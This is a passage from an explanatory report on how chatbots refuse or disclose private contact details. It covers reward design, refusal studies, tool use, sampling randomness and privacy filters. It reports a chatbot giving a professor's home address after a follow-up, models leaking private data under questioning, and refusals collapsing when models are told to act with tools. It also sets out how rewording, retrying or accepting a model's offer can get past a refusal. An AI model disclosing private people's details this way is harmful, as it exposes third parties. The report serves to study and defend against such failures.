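r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply that fully follows the policy has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and minor violations fall in between. A reply can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

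Suppose that a user asks for a professor's home address. The scores in this table are invented:

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal that suggests writing to the professor's department | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The home address | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The refusal with an alternative easily scores highest. A reward that checked only whether the model had correctly refused would have given the first two replies the same score, so training would not have taught the model to suggest an alternative. Multiplying the scores also matters, because a reply with a safety score of zero then earns zero overall, however helpful it is. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the reply giving the address would earn 1.0, uncomfortably close to the flat refusal's 1.1.

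Now suppose the model declines and offers to search further if the user supplies a few more details. Yuan and colleagues write that both scores depend on the prompt and the final response, so the graders don't see what happens if the user accepts. Because the reply contains no address, a grader could reasonably give it s = 1. It is also closer to what the user wanted than the department's contact details, so it might get h = 0.8 (another invented score). Its reward would then be 0.8, and training would favour it over the safer alternative.

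Whether this happens depends on how the safety grader interprets the policy. OpenAI's rule covers helping to locate private information as well as disclosing it, so a strict grader would give the offer a lower safety score. With these numbers, the offer scores lower overall than the department suggestion once its safety score falls below 0.75. The helpfulness score, however, favors the offer. In the paper's evaluation, which used a separate grader on a four-point scale, a flat refusal got 1 and "helpful alternatives for the user's stated goal" got 3. That scale works well when the goal is harmless and the method is risky, as with a firework display. But when the goal is to find someone's home, a company may not want to reward an alternative that serves it.

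Something similar may have led ChatGPT to offer the University of Washington students an "investigative-style" approach, but this is only an inference. The reward would explain only the offer, not the later reply, which contained the address and should have had a safety score of zero.

Safe-completion training seems to have worked. OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in the type of safety training, and outside reviewers compared their replies. The reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. In automated grading, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones, but these two models also differed in many other ways.

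There is much less evidence on personal information. The human reviewers looked only at requests involving illegal activity. The automated tests used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, of which just under 10% concerned sensitive information, a category that also included defamation and political influence. In the controlled comparison, that category had one of the largest gains in helpfulness on malicious requests. Yuan and colleagues count this as a success, which is right if the model suggested harmless alternatives. But the scores alone don't show how many of the model's suggestions moved the user closer to the person they were asking about.

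### Which refusals people prefer

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate chatbot replies. Each participant rated eight, making 3,840 ratings in all, across four categories that included privacy. The researchers told participants to imagine either a harmless or a malicious reason for each request and showed them a reply written in advance. It was one of five types:

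- **direct refusal**, with no reason
- **explanation**, which gives the reason for refusing
- **redirection**, which declines but offers related information
- **partial compliance**, which gives vague or general information without saying that it is refusing
- **full compliance**

People liked full compliance best, even when they imagined a malicious purpose. Among the other replies, they disliked direct refusals most and partial compliance least. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanation and redirection fell in between, with explanation rated slightly higher. The imagined motive had little effect on the ratings overall, although people playing a malicious user reacted more negatively to a refusal than people playing a harmless one.

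The researchers also tested six reward models, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, and found that they often ranked partial compliance lowest. If companies train with similar reward models, this would help explain why chatbots rarely reply in the way people preferred. The reward models are not necessarily wrong, because the person rating a reply is not always the person it affects. The researchers did not ask how the person whose information was requested would have rated the answer.

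Partial compliance is also a poor fit for contact details, because a chatbot can't give a phone number in general terms the way it can describe how car thieves work. It could say how academics usually publish their contact details without mentioning that it is withholding something. But users who don't realise that it has refused may conclude that the search went badly and try again, and honest users lose the chance to explain why they need the information.

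In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts, ten of them about privacy, to 16 models. They used GPT-5.5 to classify the 3,200 responses, after checking its labels against human ones on 100 examples. The models declined outright in 77% of cases. Of those refusals, 70% gave an ethical or legal reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, and only about 1% cited an inability to do what the user asked.

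That last figure bears on the professor case. "Unavailable" is a claim of inability, and OpenAI's models gave this kind of reason in only 3 of their 685 refusals in the study, so ChatGPT may have been reporting a failed search after all. If so, no guardrail had acted on the first message, and the follow-up didn't overturn a refusal. The comparison is far from conclusive, though, because few of the study's prompts asked for something that could be missing, and a chatbot that searches the web has many more chances to find nothing.

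### Next-step offers

Li and colleagues found that 55% of refusals included an offer to help with something else. Among OpenAI's models, the share rose from 4% for GPT-4o to 52% for GPT-5 and 85% for GPT-5.3. Across the same three models, the share of refusals that included an apology fell from 94% to 4%.

The jump from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is consistent with safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. But the reward can't be the only cause of such offers, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 made them in 76% of its refusals and was released six months before OpenAI published the method. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had also reported preferring replies that followed its policies and were more helpful, so the two companies may have reached a similar result in different ways. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made offers in only 13% of its refusals, but in 67% it provided an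 alternative in the same reply, compared with an average of 39% across all the models.

Most of the offers that Li and colleagues counted are probably harmless. Their definition covers proposals to change the subject and stock phrases about being happy to help with other requests. An offer to keep looking for the same address is different, but the study has no category for it. The 85% figure therefore shows how common it has become to end a refusal with an offer, but not how often that offer would lead back to what the model had just declined to provide.

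OpenAI presents offering alternatives as a form of help. Its training examples pair a refusal with "constructive alternatives", and in the paper's sample reply about pyrotechnics, GPT-5 declines to give the figures and then offers safer tasks, such as drafting a checklist of questions for a supplier. Academic researchers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, proposes a method for adding explanations and alternatives to a refusal without weakening it. Alternatives are useful because a user who needs to reach a professor about a job reference, for instance, is better off with the department's email address than with an apology.

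A more cynical explanation is that offers keep people talking, which benefits a company that earns money from use. The evidence is indirect. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to use the chatbot again, and direct refusals lowered that willingness the most. Redirection, the type closest to a next-step offer, lowered it less, but still more than partial compliance did. Participants stated their intentions after a single reply and couldn't accept an offer and continue the conversation. The study therefore suggests that an alternative makes a refusal less off-putting, but it can't show that offers lead to longer conversations or more return visits. A company could test this by randomly assigning some users to a version of its chatbot that makes no offers and comparing how much the two groups use it.

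Even if offers clearly increased engagement, that wouldn't show that a company had trained its chatbot to make them for that reason, because rewarding helpfulness could produce the same habit by accident. If raters prefer answers that end with a useful suggestion, a model may learn to add one to almost every response, whether or not it has refused. Grok's offers of a "more refined search" in Futurism's test fit this explanation, because they came after answers, not refusals. If offers are a general habit, a company that changes only how its model refuses will leave many of them in place.

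## Why does a follow-up get what the first request did not?

The students who asked ChatGPT about a professor got nothing from their first message and a home address after their follow-up. There are at least five possible explanations for a change like this:

- **The task looks different.** The first message asks the model to locate a person, while the follow-up asks it to search some records, which resembles ordinary research.
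- **The search gets better.** The follow-up adds details that make a failed search succeed, in which case the first reply was never a refusal.
- **The model carries on with its own offer.** It has already proposed the work, and the user only has to agree.
- **Tools weaken refusal.** A model may refuse less often when it can act, for instance by searching the web, than when it can only talk.
- **The second reply is another random draw.** Chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

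Several of these explanations can be true at once. The students accepted an offer and supplied details in the same message, so we can't tell from their conversation which of the two mattered.

### A change in the apparent task

A model trained on written rules has to recognise which rule a request falls under. A request for someone's home address clearly falls under a privacy rule, but a request to look through public records may not, even if the records contain that address. This would also explain why privacy instructions worked much better when Wen and Li asked models outright to identify a speaker than in *Profiling for Pennies*, where each step looked routine.

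Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated conversations between two characters, each played by a language model. One character held private information, such as a home address or a bank account number, and the other tried to obtain it. In some scenarios, the information was irrelevant to the conversation. For example, two shoppers are comparing laptops when one asks for the other's address. In others, a real process required the information, but the person asking had no right to it. For example, a buyer is waiting for a delivery, and someone from the shop's marketing team asks for the address.

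With Gemini 2.5 Flash playing both characters, the holder disclosed the information in 16 of the 27 conversations where a real process required it, and in none of the 27 where nothing did. For home addresses, the holder disclosed in eight of nine conversations where a process required the address, and in none of the nine where nothing did. A genuine need for the information seems to have made the model less careful about who was asking. However, the scenarios also differed in their activities and roles, so this need may not explain the whole gap.

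The researchers also varied how the model reasoned before each reply. In one version, it considered what a person like its character would do in that situation. In the other, it listed the available options and chose the one that best served the character's goal. In scenarios where the asker had a relevant job but no current reason to ask, the model disclosed the information in 2 of 27 conversations with the first method and 15 with the second.

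In one of those 15, a farmer was planning an irrigation system with a consultant, who brought up a grant application and asked for his tax number. Applying for a grant was not part of their task. The farmer considered asking why the consultant needed the number, but gave it because he thought asking could cause a delay. A chatbot could make the same mistake if it plans a search by choosing the step that will best complete the user's task.

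### A search that failed the first time

A model that searches for a common name may find pages about many people, with no way to choose between them. Suppose 40 people share the name. Extra details from the user might narrow them to one, and the second search would then succeed even though the guardrails hadn't changed. Grok's requests for more information in Futurism's test fit this explanation.

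The professor loses her privacy either way, but what the provider needs to fix depends on the first reply. If it was a refusal, a guardrail worked once and then failed. If it reported a failed search, there was no guardrail, and someone with a rarer name might have had their address disclosed on the first request.

The wording of a reply often doesn't show which of these happened. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, when they gave models tasks that required tools but withheld the tools. In 45% of its replies to harmless requests, Gemma 4 12B said only that it lacked the means to do the task. In another 19%, it cited both a lack of means and potential harm. By contrast, 71% of Llama 3.1 70B's replies to harmful requests were refusals that gave no reason.

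The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined on grounds of harm or without explanation, but not if it only cited missing tools. A provider could apply the same distinction to a search chatbot by checking its logs, which users usually can't see, to find out whether the model searched before replying that the information was unavailable.

### Carrying on with an offer

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier messages. If its last message offered a next step, the user can accept in one word. The user's latest message then contains no request for an address, and the fullest description of the task comes from the model. When an assistant offers something and a user accepts, most text probably continues with the assistant doing it, so a refusal would be unusual as well as inconsistent with the offer.

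This mechanism is plausible, but the available evidence is indirect and comes mainly from studies of whether models reveal more as an ordinary conversation continues. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025) presents 158 scenarios in which two to four AI agents must agree on something, such as how to divide computer chips between research teams. Each agent has private information and an instruction not to reveal it. In one example, when asked a routine question about its team's needs, an agent disclosed that the team could manage with fewer chips if its members worked overtime.

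The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3 70B. The models leaked private information in 16% to 29% of cases when the agents did not question one another, and in 51% to 60% when they did. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted a leak only if the exact value appeared in the conversation.

The conversations that Juneja and colleagues call non-adversarial were only partly so. In the version with questions, the researchers told agents that the others would not reveal their information directly and gave extra points for extracting numerical values. The comparison therefore shows the effect of determined questioning, not just of friendly follow-ups. When asked directly for a private value, GPT-4o gave it in 5.7% of cases, far below its 59.9% in the longer conversations, while Llama gave it in 82.5%, above its 60%. A longer conversation does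 not always lead to more disclosure, although the two tests differed in other ways too.

These models are now old, but somewhat newer ones had the same weakness. *MAGPIE* (October 2025), an expanded benchmark of 200 tasks, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%, despite explicit instructions not to.

*Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used gentler follow-ups. In its 792 scenarios, a model wrote messages for a user who wanted to keep something private, such as an employee who needed time off for a job interview. The researchers told the model to leave the private fact out, describe it vaguely, replace it with an invented one, or write without any protection. A simulated recipient, not told to look for anything hidden, then asked two natural follow-up questions. Another model tried to guess the private fact, first from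 the opening message alone and then from the whole conversation.

| Instruction to the model | Increase in exact guesses after the follow-ups (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Describe the fact vaguely | 11.8 |
| Leave it out | 8.3 |
| No protection | 6.2 |
| Replace it with an invented fact | 3.9 |

Guesses improved by 6.2 points even without any protection, presumably because a longer conversation contains more clues. Compared with that baseline, vague descriptions lost an extra 5.6 points and omissions an extra 2.1. Xiao and colleagues suggest that both sound evasive, which prompts more pointed questions and gives the model more chances to reveal the fact. Omission still protected the fact best overall, with the lowest leakage for all seven models, even after the follow-ups, on a score that also counted partly correct guesses.

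If evasive replies attract more questions, a chatbot that calls an address "unavailable" and offers to keep looking gives the user an obvious next question. Inventing a replacement held up best under questioning, but a chatbot can't safely do this with contact details, because an invented phone number may belong to a stranger.

Both studies looked at information that someone had already entrusted to a model, so the model could reveal it in a single sentence. A search chatbot usually has to run a search, read the results and write out the address, which gives a guardrail more chances to intervene. The percentages don't apply to searches about other people, but the studies do show that a model that withholds information at first may still reveal it later.

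Refusals can also hold or even harden under pressure. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), an attacking model pressed three chatbots for up to ten rounds and obtained no privacy failures, but only three of the conversations concerned privacy.

### How tools weaken refusal

The most detailed experiments concern tools. Rodríguez and colleagues took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public benchmark of tasks that require tools, and gave them to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They kept each request the same and changed its surroundings in steps:

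1. The model had no tools and an instruction to answer in ordinary prose.
2. The researchers described the model as an autonomous assistant but still gave it no tools.
3. They made tools visible, including web search, email and the specific functions the harmful task needed, but still asked for an answer in prose.
4. They told the model to carry out the request with the tools.

The refusal rate fell in all eight models between plain conversation and tool action, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Describing the model as an autonomous assistant made little difference, but making the tools visible lowered refusal in every model and accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall. That share rose to between 35% and 88% when the background instructions also urged the model to use its tools, even though the final instruction still asked for prose.

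The researchers ran a smaller privacy test with 250 scenarios. The background instructions told the model not to disclose private information about third parties to unauthorised recipients. The user then asked it to send such information to someone, either in an ordinary conversation or with an instruction to use a communication tool. The table gives the refusal rates from both tests. "Tools visible" refers to the version that didn't urge the model to use the tools.

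| Model | Harmful tasks: conversation | Harmful tasks: tools visible | Harmful tasks: told to act | Privacy: conversation | Privacy: told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% | 84.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% | 96.4% | 22.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% | 67.6% | 22.0% |
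| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% | 81.6% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 56.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% | 34.0% | 29.6% |

In the privacy test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 249 of the 250 requests in conversation but only one when told to act. Gemma 4 31B refused less often in conversation, but most of its refusals remained when it was told to act, so a provider that tested only conversations would have chosen the wrong model. The small drop in refusals for gpt-oss-20b could be due to chance.

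The models' internal harm signal was usually a little weaker with tools than in ordinary conversation, but still easy to read. To measure it, the researchers used conversations to find a direction inside the models that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it to the versions with tools. With tools, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 81% to 95% in conversation and 50% for guessing.

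The larger change was in the threshold, meaning how strong the signal had to be before the model refused. In conversation, models tended to refuse even when the signal was fairly weak, but when told to act with tools, they generally refused only when it was much stronger. Suppose the signal runs from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 2 in conversation and 6 with tools (all invented numbers). In both settings, a model would refuse a request that scores 9. If the request scores 4, the model would refuse it in conversation but not when acting with tools.

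This is possible because models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues found. The gap in refusal may matter especially for personal information. It was largest, at 43 to 98 percentage points, among the third of harmful requests with the weakest harm signal. A request for an address looks less harmful than most AgentHarm tasks, so a model may well refuse it in conversation but not when using tools.

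Visible tools seem to have an effect because they put the model partly into the state it enters when someone tells it to act. The researchers measured this state along a direction that separates refusing from complying, and found that most of the shift happened before they asked for any action. They can't tell which stage of training causes it. Companies may teach refusal mostly through conversations and tool use mostly through tasks the model should complete, so the model may learn to treat the presence of tools as a cue to complete the task.

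The largest commercial chatbots may behave differently, because the models tested have between 8 and 70 billion parameters and the researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could. The researchers also measured compliance in conversation by having another model judge whether the reply was a refusal, but with tools they checked whether the model had called the harmful function. They acknowledge that differences of this kind could account for some of the gap. In the privacy test, the private detail was already in the scenario, so the model had to decide whether to send it, not whether to look for it.

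If search was available for both messages, access to tools alone also can't explain why the responses differed. But a follow-up that accepts an offer to search is close to an instruction to act. In the version of the experiment that urged tool use from the start, replacing a request for prose with an instruction to act lowered Qwen3 32B's refusal rate from 73% to 29.5%, with the same tools visible throughout. A similar change could occur when a chatbot user goes from asking a question to telling the chatbot to go ahead.

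The number of steps seems to matter less. In a separate comparison, models worked through the harmful tasks over many steps, and the final refusal rate rose for four models and fell for the other four. The user sent no new messages during these runs, so they don't show how persistent questioning would affect refusals.

### The same request, tried again

To write a reply, a model calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The first few words matter most, because a reply that starts with an apology will probably continue as a refusal. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If an opening has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T).

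Suppose, for illustration, that a model can open its reply in only two ways, with a 90% chance of a refusal and a 10% chance of a search. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a search falls to 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²), or about 1.2%. At a temperature of zero, the model should always refuse, although tiny differences in how graphics chips calculate can still change the result.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this effect by sending models the same prompts with five different seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. At temperature 1, 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got a refusal with some seeds and an answer with others. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% did. Some of these flips were errors by the model that judged the replies, including at least 9 of the 81 flips recorded for one tested model at temperature 0.

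Ebead and colleagues saw the same thing in their simulations, where one model refused firmly in one run of a scenario and complied immediately in another. In one scenario, a student was owed a refund, and a fellow student asked for the account number. The researchers ran this scenario three times with each of three wordings. With two of the wordings, the holder gave the number in two runs and withheld it in the third. But the researchers repeated whole conversations, so the holder wasn't always responding to the same messages from the asker.

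Even a small chance of disclosure adds up if someone keeps trying. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of getting past the guardrail (an invented figure), a user who tried five times would have about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). A provider that tested each request only once would still record a 90% success rate for its guardrail.

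The calculation assumes that every request has the same 10% chance of disclosure. A model could also average 10% by always disclosing the address of one person in ten and never disclosing anyone else's. The chance would then still be 10% after five attempts. In *The Instability of Safety*, most prompts got the same result with every seed, so for a real chatbot with a 10% average, the chance after five attempts would probably be between 10% and 41%.

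Attempts within one conversation are not independent, either. An earlier refusal stays in the text the model is continuing and may make another refusal more likely, while an earlier offer may make one less likely. The formula therefore suits separate conversations better than a series of follow-ups.

Chance alone also would not explain a consistent pattern of refusing first and disclosing later. If it were the only cause, chatbots would disclose addresses as often in reply to opening messages as in reply to follow-ups.

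### Telling the explanations apart

A provider could tell the five explanations apart by changing one part of the conversation at a time. It could use fictional people whose details appear only on test pages, so that a failure would not expose a real person's information.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different task | Use the original and the reworded request as opening messages, with the same details in both | The reworded request gets more disclosures |
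| Better search | Add the details to the original request and check the search logs | The first search found nothing, and the fuller one succeeds |
| Own offer | Send the same follow-up after a first reply with an offer and after one without | More disclosures follow the offer |
| Tools | Put the information in the conversation, then show or hide the search tool | The model repeats the information more often when the tool is visible |
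| Chance | Repeat the original request in new conversations | It gets disclosures as often as the follow-up does |

Switching search off would be a misleading way to test how tools affect disclosure, because it also removes the model's access to the address. Disclosures would fall even if the model were no more likely to refuse. Putting the address in the conversation avoids this problem, but it tests whether the model repeats information, not whether it searches for it.

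Suppose, with invented figures, that the original request leads to disclosure in 4% of runs. Adding the details raises this to 30%, and rewording the request as well raises it to 38%. The same message leads to disclosure in 35% of runs after a plain refusal and 60% after the model's own offer. The details would then account for 26 percentage points, the offer for 25 and the wording for 8. Chance would explain very little, since repeating the original request would succeed only 4% of the time.

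The provider would need about 550 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point effect of wording at the usual 5% significance level. Outside researchers could run many of these comparisons through a developer interface, which usually lets them write the earlier messages themselves. But they couldn't normally read the provider's internal logs, and the model version they tested might lack some of the public chatbot's guardrails.

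## What can a content filter catch, and what does it miss?

Rewording a request, accepting the model's own offer or giving the model a search tool can change its response. A content filter checks the text itself, so it can apply the same test to a phone number in the first reply and in the tenth. It still has to distinguish a number the chatbot should withhold from one the user has good reason to want.

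### Three kinds of filter

Take an invented sentence that a chatbot might write: "Ana Reyes, who lives at 14 Mill Lane, is on 07700 900123, and her clinic's front desk is on 020 7946 0456." A good filter would mask her home address and mobile number and leave the front desk's number alone. The three main kinds of filter would probably produce these results:

| Kind of filter | Likely result |
|---|---|
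| Pattern matching | Ana Reyes, who lives at 14 Mill Lane, is on [PHONE], and her clinic's front desk is on [PHONE]. |
| Trained recognition | [NAME], who lives at [ADDRESS], is on [PHONE], and her clinic's front desk is on [PHONE]. |
| Language model judging context | Ana Reyes, who lives at [ADDRESS], is on [PHONE], and her clinic's front desk is on 020 7946 0456. |

Pattern matching looks for text with a fixed shape, such as digits laid out like a British phone number. It is fast and cheap, and it works well on details with strict formats. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a study of compact safety and privacy models, reports F1 scores of 88% to 100% for rules that detect items such as email addresses and bank cards. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that the filter was right to flag, with recall (R), the share of the items it should have flagged that it did flag:

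F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Pattern matching tends to miss names and street addresses because they have no fixed format. Trained recognition uses a small model that has learned from labelled examples which words are likely to be names or addresses. Presidio, a widely used free tool from Microsoft, combines both methods. But a basic recogniser identifies only the type of detail, and a chatbot that masked every name would be useless for most questions about people.

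The third option is to give a language model the text and the provider's rules, and ask which details break those rules. The model can use the words "lives at" and "front desk" to treat the two phone numbers differently. However, running a large model on every answer is slow and expensive, and that model may misjudge the same cases as the one that wrote the answer.

### Where a filter can sit

A company can filter the training data so the model has less personal information to memorise. OpenAI (2025) says it leaves out sites that mainly collect personal data, removes duplicates, and masks personal details in the remaining text. This filtering doesn't affect what a chatbot later retrieves from the web.

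A filter on the user's message can protect the user's own details, for instance by masking a bank customer's card number. It is less useful for protecting other people, because a request for someone's address may contain only a name and an employer, which also appear in many harmless questions.

If the filter checks search results, it can mask an address before the model reads the page. The model then can't pass on that address, however the user words the follow-up. A web page also usually gives the filter more context than a short answer does. But if the filter masks a clinic's phone number by mistake, the model can't give that out either.

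A filter on the answer covers numbers the model memorised, retrieved or invented. But many chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter must either hold back text while checking it or delete something the user may already have read.

A filter can be accurate enough for training data but not for live answers, where mistakes matter more. If a filter wrongly masks a restaurant's number in one of millions of training documents, the model loses almost nothing, and if it misses a private number that appears only once, the model probably won't memorise it. In a live answer, masking the restaurant's number deprives a user of the number they asked for, and missing the private number gives it to a stranger.

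### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that companies can run on their own computers. OpenAI suggests using it in training, indexing, logging and review. The company uses a specially tuned version in its own privacy work, but has not said that ChatGPT's answers pass through the filter.

OpenAI (2026) lists eight labels in the filter's model card. Six cover private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, and the other two cover account numbers and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI adapted a text-generating model to label each token using the words on both sides. For each token, the filter calculates probabilities for 33 classes. Each label has four classes, for tokens that begin, continue, end or make up the whole of a detail, and the remaining class is for text to leave alone. A further step picks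 the most likely consistent sequence of classes, so that an address can't end before it begins. Companies can adjust this step to mask more or less.

The labels separate public from private details. A phone number should get the "private phone" label only if it belongs to a private person, so the filter should not label a shop's number. It has to infer whose number it is from the surrounding words. For its own use, OpenAI has also tuned a version that labels private addresses separately from public ones, such as an official state residence.

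The example in OpenAI's announcement shows that the filter can mask too much. The filter masks a product launch date in an email about a project, although the model card reserves the "private date" label for dates that identify a private person.

OpenAI measured the filter's precision at 94.0% and its recall at 98.0% on PII-Masking-300k, a benchmark of synthetic text in several languages. It then had GPT-5.4 review the details that the filter had flagged but the benchmark had not labelled. GPT-5.4 judged that the benchmark should have labelled about 10,000 of them, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 that they checked. With those corrections, precision rose to 96.8% and recall was almost unchanged at 98.1%. OpenAI tried the same review on details that the filter had missed, but did not use the results because GPT-5.4 agreed with people only 85% of the time.

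Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter independently on 32 datasets and got lower scores. The table gives F1 for five of the English datasets:

| Text | Presidio | Privacy Filter | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| General synthetic personal data | 43.1% | 85.5% | 54.3% |
| Customer support | 43.0% | 59.6% | 42.0% |
| Financial documents | 38.8% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| Medical questions | 27.3% | 46.4% | 70.2% |
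| Legal questions | 28.5% | 45.3% | 58.7% |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all five, but GPT-4o, now an old model, did best on financial, medical and legal text. In customer support, Privacy Filter had 84% recall but only 46% precision, so more than half of what it flagged counted as a mistake. Its F1 there was 92% for phone numbers, 39% for names and 30% for addresses.

These scores probably understate how useful the filter is. Uppala counted a detail as found only if the filter marked exactly the right characters, so masking a street but not the town would count as an error. As OpenAI points out, the medical and legal datasets also label only the details of the person asking the question, so a filter loses precision when it correctly masks anyone else's name.

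Other tests by OpenAI show how much the filter depends on nearby words. It wrote short synthetic texts in which a clue to the type of detail, such as "my home landline number", came before the detail, came after it or was missing. The table gives the recall:

| Detail | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Name | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
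| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |

Missing a phone number that has no clue beside it may not be a mistake, since the number could belong to a shop. But in a chatbot, the clue is often in the user's question. If someone asks for a person's number and the chatbot replies with only the digits, a filter that checks only the reply can't tell whose number it is. Checking the question and answer together would help, but OpenAI found that recall fell as the clue got further from the detail. The result for addresses is more worrying because the filter missed most of them even with a clue directly in front.

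The filter's accuracy in non-Latin scripts is uncertain. Uppala measured an F1 below 4% for names in Persian and Ukrainian, against 40% in English. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic personal data, F1 was 88% for Arabic and 90% for Russian. Uppala used encyclopaedic and news-like text for these languages, where many of the names probably belong to public figures whom the filter is meant to ignore. That could explain low scores in every language, but not why Persian and Ukrainian scored so much lower than English.

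OpenAI warns that the filter doesn't guarantee anonymity or safety and recommends keeping human reviewers in sensitive fields such as medicine and law. It expects the filter to miss some uncommon names and to mask some public organisations. A company with different rules about what is private has to train the filter further, because the labels can't be changed with an instruction.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

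A filter's precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to its precision on live answers. Benchmark text is full of personal information, whereas most phone numbers people get from a chatbot probably belong to shops, clinics and restaurants.

In an example with invented figures, a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers containing a phone number, and 1% of them are wrongful disclosures. A filter catches 95% of those disclosures and wrongly blocks 2% of the other answers.

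| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful disclosures | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate answers | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |

The filter makes 29,300 blocks, and only 9,500 of them, about a third, are right. It is wrong about a much smaller share of legitimate answers than of disclosures, but there are 99 times as many legitimate answers. In general, if p is the share of answers that are wrongful disclosures, c the share of those that the filter catches, and w the share of legitimate answers that it wrongly blocks, then

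share of blocks that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)w).

If 10% of the answers were wrongful disclosures, 84% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. If only 1% were, the filter would have to cut its wrongful blocks from 2% of legitimate answers to about 0.1% for 90% of its blocks to be correct.

Better refusal training lowers the filter's precision. If the model learned to withhold 9,000 of the 10,000 private numbers by itself, the filter would catch 950 of the remaining 1,000 and still block 19,800 legitimate answers. Fewer than one block in 20 would then be correct, but the chatbot would disclose 50 private numbers instead of 500.

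Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because in the original example the filter is right on 98% of answers, but a filter that blocked nothing would be right on 99%. A company needs to know both how many disclosures the filter stops and how many legitimate answers it blocks.

### The names ChatGPT couldn't write

A blocklist, the simplest kind of pattern matching, looks for exact words or numbers. OpenAI added one to deep research but hasn't published its contents. Users discovered the best-known example by accident in late 2024, when ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer".

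According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024), ChatGPT would stop partway through an answer, delete what it had written and show "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error also ended the chat. It appeared even when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it, which suggests the filter was checking the answer, not just the user's message.

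Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and the company fixed the problem within days. The other five names still triggered the error when The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* appeared. OpenAI did not explain why each name was blocked, saying only that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy.

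Three of the five had complained about ChatGPT or challenged its use of their data. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had been arrested for bribery, and had invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, a law professor. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had publicly explained how to use European law to demand that OpenAI delete personal data. But Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him, Zittrain said he had not asked for a block, and there is no known reason for the block on Faber's name. The list looks more like a response to false statements and deletion requests than a way to protect contact details, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

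A block on a name affects everyone who shares it. A recruiter who asked ChatGPT to summarise a job application from a different David Faber would have received the same error. Reuben Binns, a computing professor at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that there are "lots of David Mayers out there" and that systems need a way to tell them apart.

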